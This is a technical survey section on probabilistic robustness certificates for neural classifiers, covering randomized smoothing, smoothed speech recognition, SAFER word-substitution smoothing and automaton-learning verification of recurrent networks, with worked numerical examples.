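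### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which returns the answer that $f$ gives most often on noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, not the sigmoid. For a recurrent network, $x$ is the whole sequence, and every number in every frame gets its own independent noise.

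Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent answer $A$, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that $g$ still answers $A$ after any change to $x$ with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same classifier.

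The proof is based on the worst possible $f$. Changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new distributions overlap heavily if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$. Among all classifiers that predict $A$ with probability $p_A$ on the old distribution, the one whose probability of $A$ falls the most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. By the same argument, the probability of any rival class rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The two values are equal when $\|\delta\|_2=R$. Since such a worst case exists, it is impossible to prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

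Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their algorithm uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the class $A$, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. It sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and it abstains unless the lower bound is above one half. With their settings, the chance of returning a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each input.

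### An example with 14 frames

Suppose an LSTM reads a 784-pixel image in 14 frames, and $\sigma=0.25$. The table shows the radius for different vote counts at 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Votes for $A$ | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.925 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 0.948 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

The last row is the most that 100,000 copies can ever certify, about $3.8\sigma$, even if $f$ gives the same answer everywhere.

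The radius applies to the sequence as a whole. With a radius of 0.41, an attacker may change a single frame by the full 0.41. If all 14 frames change equally, each may change by only $0.41/\sqrt{14}$, or 0.11. If all pixels change equally, each may change by only $0.41/28$, or about 0.015. For a given radius, this per-pixel limit shrinks as the sequence gets longer, because the divisor is the square root of the number of input values.

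The amount of noise can vary across the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric variants that certify regions of other shapes. In a recurrent classifier, a designer could add more noise to frames that matter less, and the certified region would extend further in those frames.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

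The guarantee applies to $g$, not to the original LSTM $f$. $f$ may give a wrong answer at a point very close to $x$, and if such points are rare enough, the noise almost never hits them and the vote barely changes. An operator who certifies $g$ but still answers with a single run of $f$ therefore has no guarantee.

Each prediction from $g$ requires running the network many times. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies, and the procedure abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change $g$'s answer, but may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure abstains.

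The network also has to work on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues train it on them. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the signal. With $\sigma=0.25$, their ImageNet classifier was correct on 67% of images and certifiably correct on 49% at radius 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, it was correct on 44% and certifiably correct on 12% at radius 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

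For a recurrent network, the work grows in proportion to the sequence length, whereas back-substitution from every time step grows with its square.

### Speech recognition

Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input fails for a speech recogniser, because it outputs a sentence instead of one of a few classes. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcriptions. They therefore used ROVER, a program that aligns several transcriptions and picks the most common word at each position. They used only 16 copies, because ROVER slows down sharply with more.

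They tested this on DeepSpeech2, a recurrent network, and on a Transformer. The table shows DeepSpeech2's results on 100 recordings. The defended versions had one extra round of training on noisy speech. The word error rate is the number of word edits needed to correct a transcription, divided by the number of words in the true sentence. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio of an attack that tries to make the model output a chosen sentence, so a lower number means a louder perturbation.

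| DeepSpeech2 | Word error rate, no attack | Attack's signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 27 dB |
| Smoothed, $\sigma=0.01$ | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothed, $\sigma=0.02$ | 14% | 8 dB |

The attack still made the smoothed models output its target sentence almost word for word, but with $\sigma=0.02$ it needed a perturbation about nine times larger. These attack results do not certify robustness.

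Olivier and Raj prove a certificate by considering only whether a transcription's word error rate relative to a sentence $s$ is below $k$. If this holds with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ on noisy copies of the input, it remains more likely than not after any change to the input with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The certificate applies to a single noisy run, not to the sentence that ROVER assembles from 16 runs. They report no certified radii in the main text, because such guarantees are "very hard to compute" for large speech models.

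Even with enough samples, the certified changes would be tiny. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 values, so the noise has a total length of about $400\sigma$, while 100,000 copies can certify a change of at most $3.8\sigma$. The certified change is therefore at least 40 dB quieter than the noise. For most recordings, Olivier and Raj put the signal-to-noise ratio at 10 to 14 dB with the smaller $\sigma$ and at 7 to 11 dB with the larger one, so the ratio for the certified changes is about 47 dB or above. The attack on the undefended model needed a ratio of 27 dB, which means a perturbation at least ten times larger. The noise levels are approximate, since doubling $\sigma$ should lower the ratio by 6 dB and the paper's two ranges differ by only 3, but an error of that size is much smaller than the 20 dB difference. The certificate therefore can't explain the robustness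 measured with attacks.

### Random word substitution

For text, *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces the Gaussian noise with random word substitutions. Each word $x$ has a perturbation set $P_x$ of up to 100 related words. The smoothed classifier replaces every word in the sentence with a random word from its set, runs the network on the result, and takes the most frequent answer over many draws.

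If an attacker swaps $x$ for a synonym $x'$, the draws come from $P_{x'}$ instead. The two sets have the same size and usually share most of their words. Let $q_x$ be the smallest shared fraction over all synonyms of $x$. If the attacker may replace every word, the probability of any answer changes by at most

$$q_X=1-\prod_i q_{x_i}.$$

The answer is certified if the most frequent class leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$ plus an allowance for sampling error. With 5,000 draws, two classes and 99% confidence, that allowance is 0.046.

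Suppose only two words in a sentence have synonyms with different perturbation sets, and their shared fractions are 0.95 and 0.90. Then $q_X = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.145$, and the lead has to exceed 0.336. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, but a vote of 65% to 35% is not, because its lead is only 0.30.

The product shrinks quickly in a long text. With 200 replaceable words and a shared fraction of 0.99 for each, $q_X$ is 0.87, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. The method can work on film reviews because many words belong to small groups of linked synonyms. All the words in such a group have the same perturbation set, so their shared fraction is exactly 1.

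Larger perturbation sets overlap more but garble the text. For a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues report:

| Maximum size of perturbation set | Accuracy on unchanged text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Jia and colleagues' interval training reached 79.7% in the same test, on the same kind of network. The gap was wider on Amazon reviews, which have five labels, at 24.9% against 14.0%. Ye and colleagues also certified 87.4% of the IMDB reviews for BERT, a large pretrained Transformer, without having to derive bounds for its layers. They did not test a recurrent network. The theorem would apply to one unchanged, but the certified accuracy would depend on how well the network tolerates random words.

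Interval bounds prove robustness with certainty for the network itself, whereas each SAFER certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and has up to a 1% chance of being false. At that rate, about a dozen of the 1,250 test reviews could have false certificates.

### Learning an automaton and checking it

In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues use sampling differently. They consider networks that read a word (a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet) and accept or reject it. A finite automaton also accepts or rejects words, using a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. It resembles a recurrent network whose hidden state can take only finitely many values, and algorithms can check it exactly.

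The user supplies a property in the form of an automaton that accepts every permitted word. The method then runs a loop.

1. A learning algorithm asks the network about selected words and builds an automaton that agrees with its answers.
2. A model checker, a program that compares the two automata exhaustively, searches for a word that the learned automaton accepts and the property forbids.
3. If it finds one, the method runs the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, the error is real. If not, the learned automaton was wrong, and the learner corrects it.
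4. If the model checker finds nothing, the method draws random words to look for any that the network accepts and the learned automaton rejects. Such a word goes back to the learner. If enough draws reveal none, the method reports that the property holds, with a statistical guarantee.

The learned automaton can also show a pattern behind an error. Suppose a network should reject any session in which "read" comes before "login", but it accepts "ping, read". If "ping" returns the automaton to the state it was in before, the automaton also accepts any number of pings followed by "read". The method can then test these longer sessions on the network, a technique called pumping.

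An earlier version, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), tests LSTMs against 138 specifications. It guarantees, with a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, that a randomly drawn word violates the property with a probability below $\varepsilon$, and it sets both parameters to 0.0005. About 15,200 words are enough to establish this if none of them violates the property. The paper takes its sample count from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires far more words, but it swaps $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ in the printed formula. The swap makes no difference when the two are equal, but with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the printed formula gives fewer than 500 words, while the guarantee requires about 23,000.

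The later version adds robustness certification. The method suits this because an automaton can accept exactly the words within a given number of edits of an original word. But a statistical guarantee is weak here, because an attacker needs only one variant that changes the network's answer. A string of 100 letters has about 3.1 million variants with exactly two letters replaced. If the method draws from these uniformly, the guarantee allows about 1,500 of them to change the answer. If only one does, 15,200 draws will miss it 99.5% of the time.

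### What a probabilistic guarantee can replace

Smoothing and automaton learning both give guarantees that hold with a stated confidence. Smoothing samples noise to estimate $p_A$, and its theorem then covers every change within the radius. Automaton learning samples inputs, so it bounds only how often random inputs fail. CLEVER-RNN also uses sampling but provides no guarantee.

The small chance of error is rarely a good reason to reject smoothing. In the 14-frame example, with 95,000 of 100,000 votes, lowering that chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 0.406 to 0.401. Smoothing can therefore replace a deterministic certificate when the operator can deploy the smoothed classifier and an $\ell_2$ radius for the whole sequence describes the threat. It can't certify an LSTM that is already in use and answers after a single run.

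Ryou and colleagues object that automaton learning can't give deterministic guarantees. They are right about its findings that a network is robust, which suit random inputs better than inputs an attacker chooses. A counterexample needs no confidence level, because anyone can run the network on it and see the error.
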